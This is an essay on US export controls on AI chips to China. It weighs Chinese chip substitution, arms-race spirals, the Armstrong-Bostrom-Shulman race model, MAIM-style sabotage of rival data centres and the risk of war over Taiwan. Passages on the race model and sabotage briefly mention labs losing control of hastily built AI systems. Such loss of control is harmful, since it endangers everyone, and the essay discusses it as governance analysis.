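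Still, the software barrier looks lower than Huang's argument requires. Just Security compares AI chips to generators, which an owner can replace with another maker's once they are running. Anthropic started on Nvidia's chips and now optimises its training for Amazon's, while also using Google's. Google trains Gemini on its own chips. Chinese labs have a strong political reason to leave CUDA, which neither company had. If leaving is this feasible, selling chips to China won't keep it on Nvidia's platform once Huawei has enough good chips to offer. That also means supporters of the controls can't count on CUDA to delay the switch.

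One could defend Huang by arguing that Chinese companies only had to rewrite their software once. On this view, they had no reason to do it while Nvidia's chips were easy to get, the controls forced them to, and now they can switch between suppliers with little extra work. I think this is the best version of the claim about software, but like the argument about trust, it is mostly about what Washington should have done in 2022.

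The switch to Chinese chips is far from complete. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that the rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. The companies could still cancel these orders. They also placed the bulk orders for Huawei's Ascend chips, so they seem to be buying whatever chips they can get.

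### When could substitution become large?

Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to make 7-nanometre chips with an older generation of equipment. This takes more steps, and each step can spoil the chip. Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as the number of factories. A plant with a 40% yield needs twice as much silicon and machine time as one with an 80% yield to produce the same number of working chips.

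Memory may be the tighter limit at the moment. The industry analyst firm Futurum estimates in *Escape Velocity* that each of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and it considers the supply of these stacks the binding constraint. It expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to ship in 2026 a type of memory that the Korean company SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, and to ship the next type in 2027. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the fundamental constraint is manufacturing equipment. The two views are compatible, since CXMT needs advanced equipment too.

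Huang answers that China can compensate for worse chips by using more of them. According to bsbarkur's (2026) notes on the April interview, in *YouTube Research*, he argued that China has abundant energy and empty data centres, and can "gang up" 7-nanometre chips into one large system. This would work if China had enough chips, but Mowshowitz replies that its capacity to make even much worse ones is severely limited. At the Hudson Institute's ratio of five to eight Huawei chips per Nvidia chip, 750,000 Ascend chips equal about 95,000 to 150,000 Nvidia chips, a small fraction of what American companies install in a year.

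Estimates of when this will change differ by more than a decade. Huang says that China has enough chips already. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that this date was "not credible" for leading-edge chips, though it might be achievable for older ones and for packaging. Futurum says that in 2028 a turn in the memory market could give China a chance to catch up. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 15 years, given in early 2025, would put the change between 2035 and 2040.

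Huang and Ren have reasons to name an early date. Huang wants permission to sell, and Ren was speaking to the head of state whose support his company needs. Amodei has an incentive to name a late one. Their dates also refer to different things. China could reach 70% self-sufficiency by making nearly all its own chips for cars and washing machines while still importing the best AI chips. It could also lack the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2035 but have built so many older ones that the gap no longer mattered much.

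The critical-window argument doesn't depend on when China becomes fully self-sufficient in chips. CSIS argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors, which makes the compute gap the right measure of them, and that gap can be wide even while China's chip industry grows. Only the production that the controls have added counts against them. Suppose China would have reached some level of output in 2034 without controls and reaches it in 2031 because of them. The controls have then added only the extra output before 2034, unless the early start also leaves China's industry permanently larger.

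Some of this extra production is already arriving, as factories that SMIC planned in 2023 in response to the first controls could be making chips by now. But McGuire estimates that H200 sales alone could have given China about as much compute as it can make in a year. China would also have made some of its own chips without the controls. So in 2027 and 2028, the controls almost certainly take away more compute than they add, provided that they block chips Beijing would otherwise let in. Tightening them now would add little to Chinese production before about 2029. If companies lost the chips they rent in Malaysia, Huawei couldn't fill a sudden rush of orders from them, because the factories it would need don't exist yet.

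After that the answer is much less certain. Rhodium's projections for 2030 depend most on how well China expands production, and nobody has shown how much of that expansion the controls would cause. Even Amodei expects China's industry to have caught up, or nearly caught up, by the mid-2030s. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 or 2028 can therefore accept most of Huang's causal argument and still favour the controls, because the substitution they cause will mostly come after the window. If automated research arrives in the early 2030s, much of that substitution could happen within the window.

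## Do controls provoke arming and racing?

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind, which convinces the first that it was right to be afraid. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Critics of the chip controls think the United States is starting such a spiral with China over AI. If the critics are right, the controls could do harm during the critical window itself, whereas most of the extra Chinese chipmaking they cause will come later.

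A security dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips raise this problem because the same chips can help design a drug or a weapon. The dilemma is also worse when neither side knows what the other has. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of what it can do are also often wrong.

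### How the spiral would work

The spiral would begin with the reasons Americans give for the controls. In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Aschenbrenner and Amodei later argued publicly that a lead in AI could bring lasting military dominance. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

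A Chinese official who believes these statements will conclude that a lead in AI is very valuable and that the United States intends to keep it. The official will therefore think China should spend more on chips and AI and distrust American suppliers, and perhaps American proposals on AI safety too, since these could be another way of holding China back.

American officials then see Chinese spending rise and take it as proof of a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chinese officials can cite that recommendation in their next budget request, and the cycle can repeat.

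Whether controls provoke arming and racing depends on the stated reasons for them as well as on the restrictions themselves. When BIS announced the controls in October 2022, it cited weapons programmes and surveillance, not superintelligence. Supporters of the critical-window argument can't avoid the subject, because they accept the drawbacks of the controls on the grounds that the coming lead will be decisive. They have to persuade Congress of this in essays that Chinese officials can also read.

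The spiral might never start, for either of two reasons. Chinese leaders might not believe that AI will be decisive, in which case the controls would annoy them without making them race. Or they might have wanted to lead in AI all along. China's national AI plan of 2017, issued five years before the first of the present controls, already aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If China would pursue dominance whatever the United States did, American restraint would give up the compute edge without slowing that pursuit.

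Lifting the controls could also cause alarm in the United States. With several times more chips, Chinese labs would probably get closer to the American ones, and Americans who already believe they are in a race would want to speed up.

### The critics' evidence

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, makes the broadest case that controls provoke arming and racing in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay that draws partly on his earlier work with the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin. He worries most that as US and Chinese companies approach AGI, neither government will know how close the other is, and each may consider a cyberattack or a military strike on the other's data centres for fear that it is about to lose. He also thinks the controls shut China out of international work on AI safety, and that no set of rules can be global without China.

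Triolo's evidence is partly first-hand. He attended a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented its new network of AI safety organisations, and reports that American blacklists were making it harder for Chinese AI organisations to join conferences. He is less convincing on costs, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars without giving a source. He concedes that officials in Beijing had probably not "thought through the full implications" of the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins. So on his own account, the most dangerous part of the spiral had not started by 2025.

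Triolo also sees a critical window, but his is for agreeing on safeguards. He thought both countries had enough compute for at least two more generations of models, which left about 24 months before a race to AGI took over. That period ends in mid-2027, close to when Amodei expects powerful AI. Both men think the next few years matter most, but they want governments to use them in nearly opposite ways.

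Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, goes further in a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The story's origin is a good reason to distrust it, but it is not direct evidence about China, because the story would also come mostly from foreigners if China were racing in secret.

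In *Strategic Stalemates*, legal scholars Liu and Lee (2026) make a narrower argument that people sometimes confuse with these. They argue that export controls often unintentionally strengthen Chinese self-reliance and research, and may break World Trade Organization rules. Those rules allow exceptions for essential security interests, but Liu and Lee think commercial or dual-use chips and AI models don't qualify. None of this implies an arms race, since a country that no longer trusts its suppliers can build its own chip industry without planning to reach superintelligence first.

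Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. The United States might lose it. The race might cause a war, for example by giving leaders less time to decide in a crisis or by making one side fear that it will soon be much weaker. People might also lose control of AI systems that developers built too quickly. The paper is a useful survey of the arguments, but its evidence that China isn't racing consists mostly of other people's judgements, many of them from 2025.

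### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The Chinese government has put most of its public effort into getting AI used. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the use of AI agents and smart devices by people and businesses to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) defends this priority, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's historical argument that countries gain wealth and power more by using new technologies across their economies than by inventing them first. Someone who accepts this theory would not see AI as a race won by the first country to reach a particular milestone.

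What the government allows is better evidence than plans, which can mislead. Moonshot let anyone download its best model, Kimi K3. A government that regarded such models as the key to military dominance would hardly have permitted this. A country racing to build superintelligence would also have let in the H200s that American licences allowed, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, even though servers containing them sold there for three times the previous year's price.

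Some influential Chinese figures also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks such doubts are more common among influential people in China than in the United States. If so, these Chinese figures might see no reason to hurry and then be surprised by an intelligence explosion in the United States.

There is evidence on the other side, mostly from companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to artificial superintelligence in September 2025, and DeepSeek has always said that its goal is AGI. Chinese labs have rented and smuggled foreign chips on a large scale. Beijing slightly eased its limits on H200s in July 2026, and it wanted the imported chips used for training. But some American companies have these ambitions too, and a company racing is different from a state racing. Rendall and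 colleagues look for the kind of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and don't yet find them at that level.

American behaviour has moved closer to that description in 2026. The June order restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment. Chinese labs were still publishing their best models. Nothing in 2026 shows that the Chinese government has switched from deploying AI to racing for superintelligence, although its distrust of American technology has clearly grown. It could have a secret programme. Chinese labs are also only six to eight months behind, so the government could join a race quickly if it changed its mind.

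The weak evidence that China is racing is a problem for both sides. Supporters of the controls often justify them by pointing to a Chinese race. Critics say the controls provoke one, but the controls have been in force for more than four years, and if China still isn't racing, they haven't provoked a race yet. Rendall and colleagues avoid the contradiction by arguing that China may later feel forced to race if the American story takes hold. That is plausible, and it would be more likely after visible signs of an intelligence explosion in an American lab, because Chinese leaders would then have direct evidence of the stakes and wouldn't have to rely on arguments like those in Amodei's essays.

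So far the idea of a race has had a clearer effect in Washington. The White House called its 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race", and opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, regularly cite the risk of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the value of any temporary lead over China depends on what it does for national security, and that racing without safeguards damages security in the short and long run. If fear of China leads the United States to drop its own safety rules, that can do harm even if China never responds.

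### Minerals, trade complaints and the reply to Amodei

China has retaliated against American controls, mainly by restricting mineral exports. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. Some of its restrictions were not responses to the chip controls, so the order of events matters in judging which ones were.

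The clearest case came in December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, but this was probably mainly a response to the sweeping tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier. Triolo counts these mineral restrictions as retaliation for the technology controls. He expected them to cause production stoppages at carmakers, and then the much larger expense of building a supply chain outside China.

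In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed the right to license some foreign-made products containing very small amounts of Chinese material. The United States had used the same legal idea in its foreign direct product rule to control chips made in Taiwan. Ten days before China's announcement, BIS had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, both governments suspended their new rules.

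These events look like a security dilemma in trade. Each government answered the other's restriction with one of its own, and China copied an American method. They don't look much like an arms race, because China responded by restricting mineral exports and complaining to the World Trade Organization, and neither brings superintelligence closer.

The retaliation still affects the critical-window argument because it gives Beijing a way to get the controls loosened. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how export controls, once narrow and mostly agreed with allies, have become something the United States imposes alone and even negotiates in trade deals. If the advantage from the controls depends on the next trade deal, it may disappear in the year it is needed. This is a more immediate problem for supporters than the possibility that China will start racing, and it is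 one reason Rhodium doubts that Washington will enforce the rules strictly.

In September 2026 Beijing also replied to the argument itself. In his essay calling for slower AI development, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated one chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

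The state-run Global Times published reactions from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation on pacing AI while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

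Liu's remark comes close to describing the spiral, because governments protect strategic infrastructure, keep it secret and sometimes attack their rivals'. The ministry's reply also shows growing distrust, but in it the ministry accuses the United States of seeking hegemony and doesn't say that superintelligence will decide anything. Beijing also wants the controls lifted, so it has a reason to complain about them whatever it believes about AI.

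### Would a wider lead make the race safer?

Supporters of the controls reply that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want a lead long enough to pause for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that can be used to test this claim about close races.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care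 who wins as long as the AI works, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount D. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, that is, as long as s is at most D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e.

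The leader's safety is thus its lead divided by enmity. The lead is measured against what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If that would save a lab 12 months, a lead of 6 months counts as 0.5. On this illustrative assumption, the chance of disaster would be:

| Enmity | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
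| 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

The model supports both the claim that a wider lead is safer and the critics' claim that hostility is dangerous. In the model, controls make the race safer whenever they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity. For example, controls that double the lead from 3 months to 6 but also double enmity from 0.5 to 1 leave the risk at 50%. If they raise enmity only to 0.75, the risk falls to 33%.

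That condition favours supporters of the controls. If strict enforcement extended the American lead over Chinese models from 6–8 months to 12–14, as a rough calculation earlier suggested, the lead would nearly double. Enmity would also have to nearly double to cancel the benefit, and in the model it can't go above 1. If the two governments are already quite hostile, the controls can't raise enmity much further.

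The model may not describe the actual race. D is the gap between the first and second teams, and in late 2026 both are American. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic, then in the model Anthropic's safety depends on that one-month lead, however far behind Moonshot is. Export controls don't widen that lead. American companies may have less enmity towards one another than towards China, which would help, but a domestic law would help more.

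The leader in the model also has no use for a lead except to be careful, because finishing sooner brings no extra benefit once it is sure to win. A government that expects each additional year of lead to be worth ten years of military progress, as Aschenbrenner does, would see a benefit in finishing sooner. Rendall and colleagues criticise him for assuming that the United States would treat safety as an important goal, and they find little sign that the present administration does.

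Even a government that wanted to be careful might not learn enough about safety in the time it gained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that much safety research depends on studying AI systems at a given level of ability while they are the newest available. A racing developer spends less time at each level, so it knows less about safety when it reaches the next one. This is a sound objection to speeding up, but export controls mainly slow down Chinese developers. They speed up American labs only to the extent that those labs get chips that would have gone to China, as certainly happens with some chips when supply is scarce.

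The model also treats only the winner's AI as dangerous, although in reality a team that is far behind could still build something reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people act when they fall behind, using data from 338 participants who raced in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised the chance of a costly setback at the end if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

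The experiment did not confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful and those behind less careful, but this result was borderline and was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

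If the pattern is real, a wide lead makes the leader more careful and the follower less careful. The strong response to an opponent's last move is what a security dilemma would predict. But the players risked only their own winnings, whereas a lab that loses control of a powerful AI endangers everyone, including its rival. People might behave differently if the game included that shared risk.

Models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because no team can see a rival close behind and panic. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose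 only once. The two firms choose repeatedly, and a firm that will hold back only while its rival does needs to be able to see what the rival is doing.

### The threat of sabotage

A trailing country that can't win the race might try to stop it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let the rival use AI to gain permanent dominance. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

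Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival finished its project. It could start by hacking training runs, then escalate to covert sabotage, such as cutting a data centre's cables, and finally to missile strikes. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that this is feasible because the leading AI projects need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and most labs have poor security. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, the same event that supporters of chip controls build their critical window around.

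This threat changes the calculation about leads. In the Armstrong model, the trailing team is better off when the leader is further ahead, because a leader with a longer lead is more careful. With enmity at 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.25 to the trailing team if the lead is 3 months and 0.5 if it is 6 months. The trailing team would therefore have less reason to sabotage a distant leader than a close one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a wider lead brings the trailing team closer to complete subjection, so in the model's terms enmity rises with the lead instead of staying fixed. At an enmity of 1, the trailing team gets nothing from the leader's success, however safe the AI is, and only the cost and danger of an attack would deter it from sabotage.

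A follower whose enmity is above 1 would prefer a disaster to losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes it seriously, comparing it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A lead that makes the American labs safer could therefore make their data centres a target, a risk missing from the usual argument for a wide lead.

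Delaney divides the argument about sabotage into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack or threaten American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one person's judgements, but they show how each step can be more likely than not while the combined outcome remains unlikely.

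The main doubts are about whether China would be willing to act. An attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war, and automated research will probably develop gradually, with no clear moment to strike. China might also expect to catch up by stealing the model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. For example, nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested that limit. They also expect an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would give a rival time to notice it. In a one-month takeoff, China might not have that time, and would have to act beforehand on suspicion or not at all.

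Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with the critical-window argument over how heavily to secure AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects so much that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, but Aschenbrenner considered securing the labs the most urgent task. A government could protect model weights from theft while leaving its data centres exposed to attack, but few governments would agree to stay vulnerable to reassure a rival.

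*Superintelligence Strategy* also supports export controls on chips, but as a nonproliferation measure, mainly to know where advanced chips are and keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. China has an interest in that too. Records of where chips are would also help each government check what the other is doing, and Hendrycks and Khoja list systems that verify a chip's location among the tools for making deterrence more stable. According to Triolo, Schmidt himself now thinks the existing controls have sped up China's progress in AI. A government could in principle license and track every advanced chip while still allowing many to be sold to China. This would serve nonproliferation without creating the large compute advantage that the critical-window argument requires.

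## Do controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, little more than 100 miles from the Chinese mainland. Critics who say that the controls increase the risk of a war over the island often conflate three reasons. China would lose less from a disruption at TSMC if the United States had already cut it off from the company's best chips. It could gain on the United States by stopping those chips from reaching American companies. Or it might hope to seize the factories and run them. China would need the factories almost undamaged to run them, but their survival wouldn't matter if it only wanted to deny chips to the United States.

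### From shield to target

People in Taiwan and abroad have long called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". On this view, China won't attack because an attack would wreck an industry it needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that the controls could reverse this protection. Bresnick works at the Georgetown centre where several planners of the 2022 controls had worked, so the argument doesn't come simply from opponents of the controls.

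They think the peace was weakening for reasons other than the controls. Taiwanese voters increasingly reject unification, China's armed forces have modernised very quickly, and Americans are tired of foreign wars. The controls add to the danger by leaving American companies more dependent than Chinese ones on the island's chips. Chinese companies are short of compute. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted this in 2024, and DeepSeek delayed a model because it didn't have enough. American companies have plenty, but nearly all of it comes from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders feared that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to achieve both unification and a more even AI race.

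They think timing makes this worse. In August 2025 they thought the United States was unlikely to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A war before then would do the most damage to American AI, since the damage would shrink as factories opened elsewhere. China would therefore have a closing window of its own. That window overlaps with forecasts of AGI within a few years and with Xi Jinping's order that the military be ready to invade by 2027. The Communist Party also holds a congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

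The overlap with 2027 is partly a coincidence. In 2020, two years before the present controls, Beijing announced a goal of modernising its military by 2027. Being ready to invade is also different from deciding to. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's decision, and they consider it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. They describe what could happen if he came to believe it was while the United States still depended on Taiwan.

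### What China would lose

The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes how controls might make China less dependent on Taiwanese chips while the United States stays dependent. Chinese leaders could then decide that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own. The brief links this danger to slow AI timelines, because China needs years to build a chip industry that could replace Taiwan's.

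Pham and Scholten (2026) develop the idea further in *The Chain of Peace*, arguing that trade deters war when it includes goods a country can't replace, and that the total volume of trade matters much less. The controls force China to find replacements even in peacetime. Once it has paid for them, it has less to lose from a war. Pham and Scholten also draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A government that expects the United States to keep withholding the best chips has less future trade to protect.

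This effect depends on how well the controls work. TSMC makes most of the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in, rent or buy under licence, so as long as they can get these chips, a war would cut off new supplies. The leaks that weaken the American compute edge also preserve some of the silicon shield. The November rule on remote access will reduce both the leaks and the shield if BIS enforces it.

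But AI chips are only one of the things China gets from Taiwan. Taiwan also makes vast numbers of older chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, and the United States doesn't stop China from buying most of these chips. Chinese factories put many of them into goods for export. Losing this supply would be expensive for China, and so would the sanctions and collapse in trade that would probably follow an invasion.

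Beijing has also reduced China's dependence on TSMC by keeping most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland, so the controls have probably only slightly reduced how much a war would hurt China so far. The effect will grow as Chinese chipmaking improves, so it is mainly a problem for the 2030s.

Pham and Scholten assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. They accept that someone who thinks the danger is high now and low later might prefer a short-term technological edge, and many supporters of the critical-window argument do think the next few years matter most. But Pham and Scholten doubt that the controls deliver even a short-term edge, because Washington keeps tightening and loosening them.

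### What China would gain by denying chips to the United States

China could stop Taiwan's chip exports without capturing a factory. Missiles could destroy the plants, and a blockade could keep out the imported fuel and chemicals they need. A blockade would be easier to reverse than an invasion, and Beijing might hope that the United States wouldn't go to war over it.

American dependence on Taiwan has fallen a little since August 2025. TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in high volume since late 2024, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it now contributes to profits. TSMC is installing machines in the second factory. *台积电法说会* (张), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that this factory should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. A third should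 make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, is further behind. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for it. Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. The American company Amkor may be able to package chips in the United States sooner. In June, it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging there (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). In September, Amkor raised its planned investment in an Arizona campus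 to about $12 billion because customers had already committed to more than the first phase could handle.

TSMC is also expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad. In October it planned 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six elsewhere. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* puts Arizona's share of the company's 2-nanometre and more advanced capacity at around 30% once TSMC completes every factory it has announced. TSMC has committed a total of $265 billion to Arizona, but when an analyst asked for a schedule on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market. The 2030 estimate therefore still looks about right, and full independence would take much longer.

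A war in 2027 or 2028 would therefore stop most of the growth in American compute, but it wouldn't remove the chips already in American data centres. Rhodium's lower projection for 2027 puts the American stock at seven times China's. If a war froze the American stock at that level and China's kept growing by 50% a year, China would need nearly five years to catch up. At the higher projection of twelve times, it would need about six. Both estimates ignore chips wearing out, which would hurt the United States more, and continued production in Arizona, which would help it. The 50% growth rate is also optimistic, because China would lose its own access to Taiwanese chips.

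China could still gain a lot from attacking Taiwan if automated AI research were several years away and needed far more chips than American companies have now. If American compute would otherwise have doubled every year, freezing it in 2027 would leave the United States in 2029 with a quarter of the compute it expected. But if AI can improve its own software quickly on existing chips, as in the twelve-month takeoff described earlier, a blockade that began when the takeoff did would hardly slow it. To prevent an American intelligence explosion, China would have to attack Taiwan well beforehand, when there would be weaker evidence that one was coming.

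The chip factories in Arizona could make war less likely in some ways and more likely in others. Each one that opens reduces what China could gain by denying chips to the United States. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that expecting more to open gives China a reason to act sooner. Pham and Scholten add that the United States would be less willing to fight for Taiwan's factories if it had enough of its own.

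### Could China seize the factories?

American officials used to worry more about this than they now do about denial. In 2021 Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan could put America two chip generations behind instead of two ahead. A year later a Chinese economist said that China "must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) quotes both and concludes that TSMC would be a "hollow prize".

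TSMC can't make its best chips without a steady supply of foreign goods and services. Its extreme ultraviolet machines come from ASML, which depends on German companies for light sources and optics. Specialty chemicals come from Japan, and most chip design software is American. An occupying army would lose these inputs immediately. It would also have to persuade TSMC's engineers to work for it, and fighting could easily damage the plants. When he was TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu said nobody could control the company by force. Pham and Scholten add that ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

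The controls give China more reason to seize TSMC, since it can't freely buy the chips it wants. Chinese engineers might also learn something from captured machines, even broken ones. But the allied governments that now withhold equipment from China could also withhold supplies and spare parts from an occupied TSMC. Capture would be more useful if China could make all the inputs itself, but Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030. By then it would also need TSMC less. This is the weakest of the three reasons for war, and it adds almost nothing to the risk during a critical window in the next few years.

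### The logic of preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". He argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some division of what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. One reason they may still fail to agree is a commitment problem. A state that is getting stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will make it keep that promise once it is strong enough. The weakening state knows this and may fight while it still has a chance.

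Suppose we score outcomes for Beijing from 0 to 100, where 100 means it gets everything it wants in its dispute with the United States and Taiwan, and 0 means it gets nothing. Beijing thinks it has an even chance of winning a war now, which is worth 50 points on average, and expects the damage from the war to take away 25, so war is worth 25. It waits if it expects 35 points from a peaceful future, but prefers war if it expects only 20, even though the war would be very damaging and it might well lose.

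Belief in an intelligence explosion can lower the value of waiting enough for Beijing to prefer war, even if war itself looks no more attractive than before. Suppose Beijing values waiting at 35 if AI progresses gradually, but at only 5 if the United States turns its compute edge into lasting dominance. If it gives each outcome a 50% chance, waiting is worth 20. If it values war at 25, it prefers war once it thinks the chance of American dominance is above one in three.

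The United States would lose from a war too, so it would promise Beijing 30 points to avoid one, and Beijing would accept if it believed the promise. Aschenbrenner's proposal to share the benefits of superintelligence is a bargain of this kind. But the United States would have to keep its promise after it had become strong enough to ignore it. The United States could also compensate Beijing in advance, which works in Fearon's analysis as long as the coming shift in power isn't too large. A slow shift leaves time for repeated bargains, but many supporters of the critical-window argument predict a sudden and decisive shift, which is the hardest kind to bargain over.

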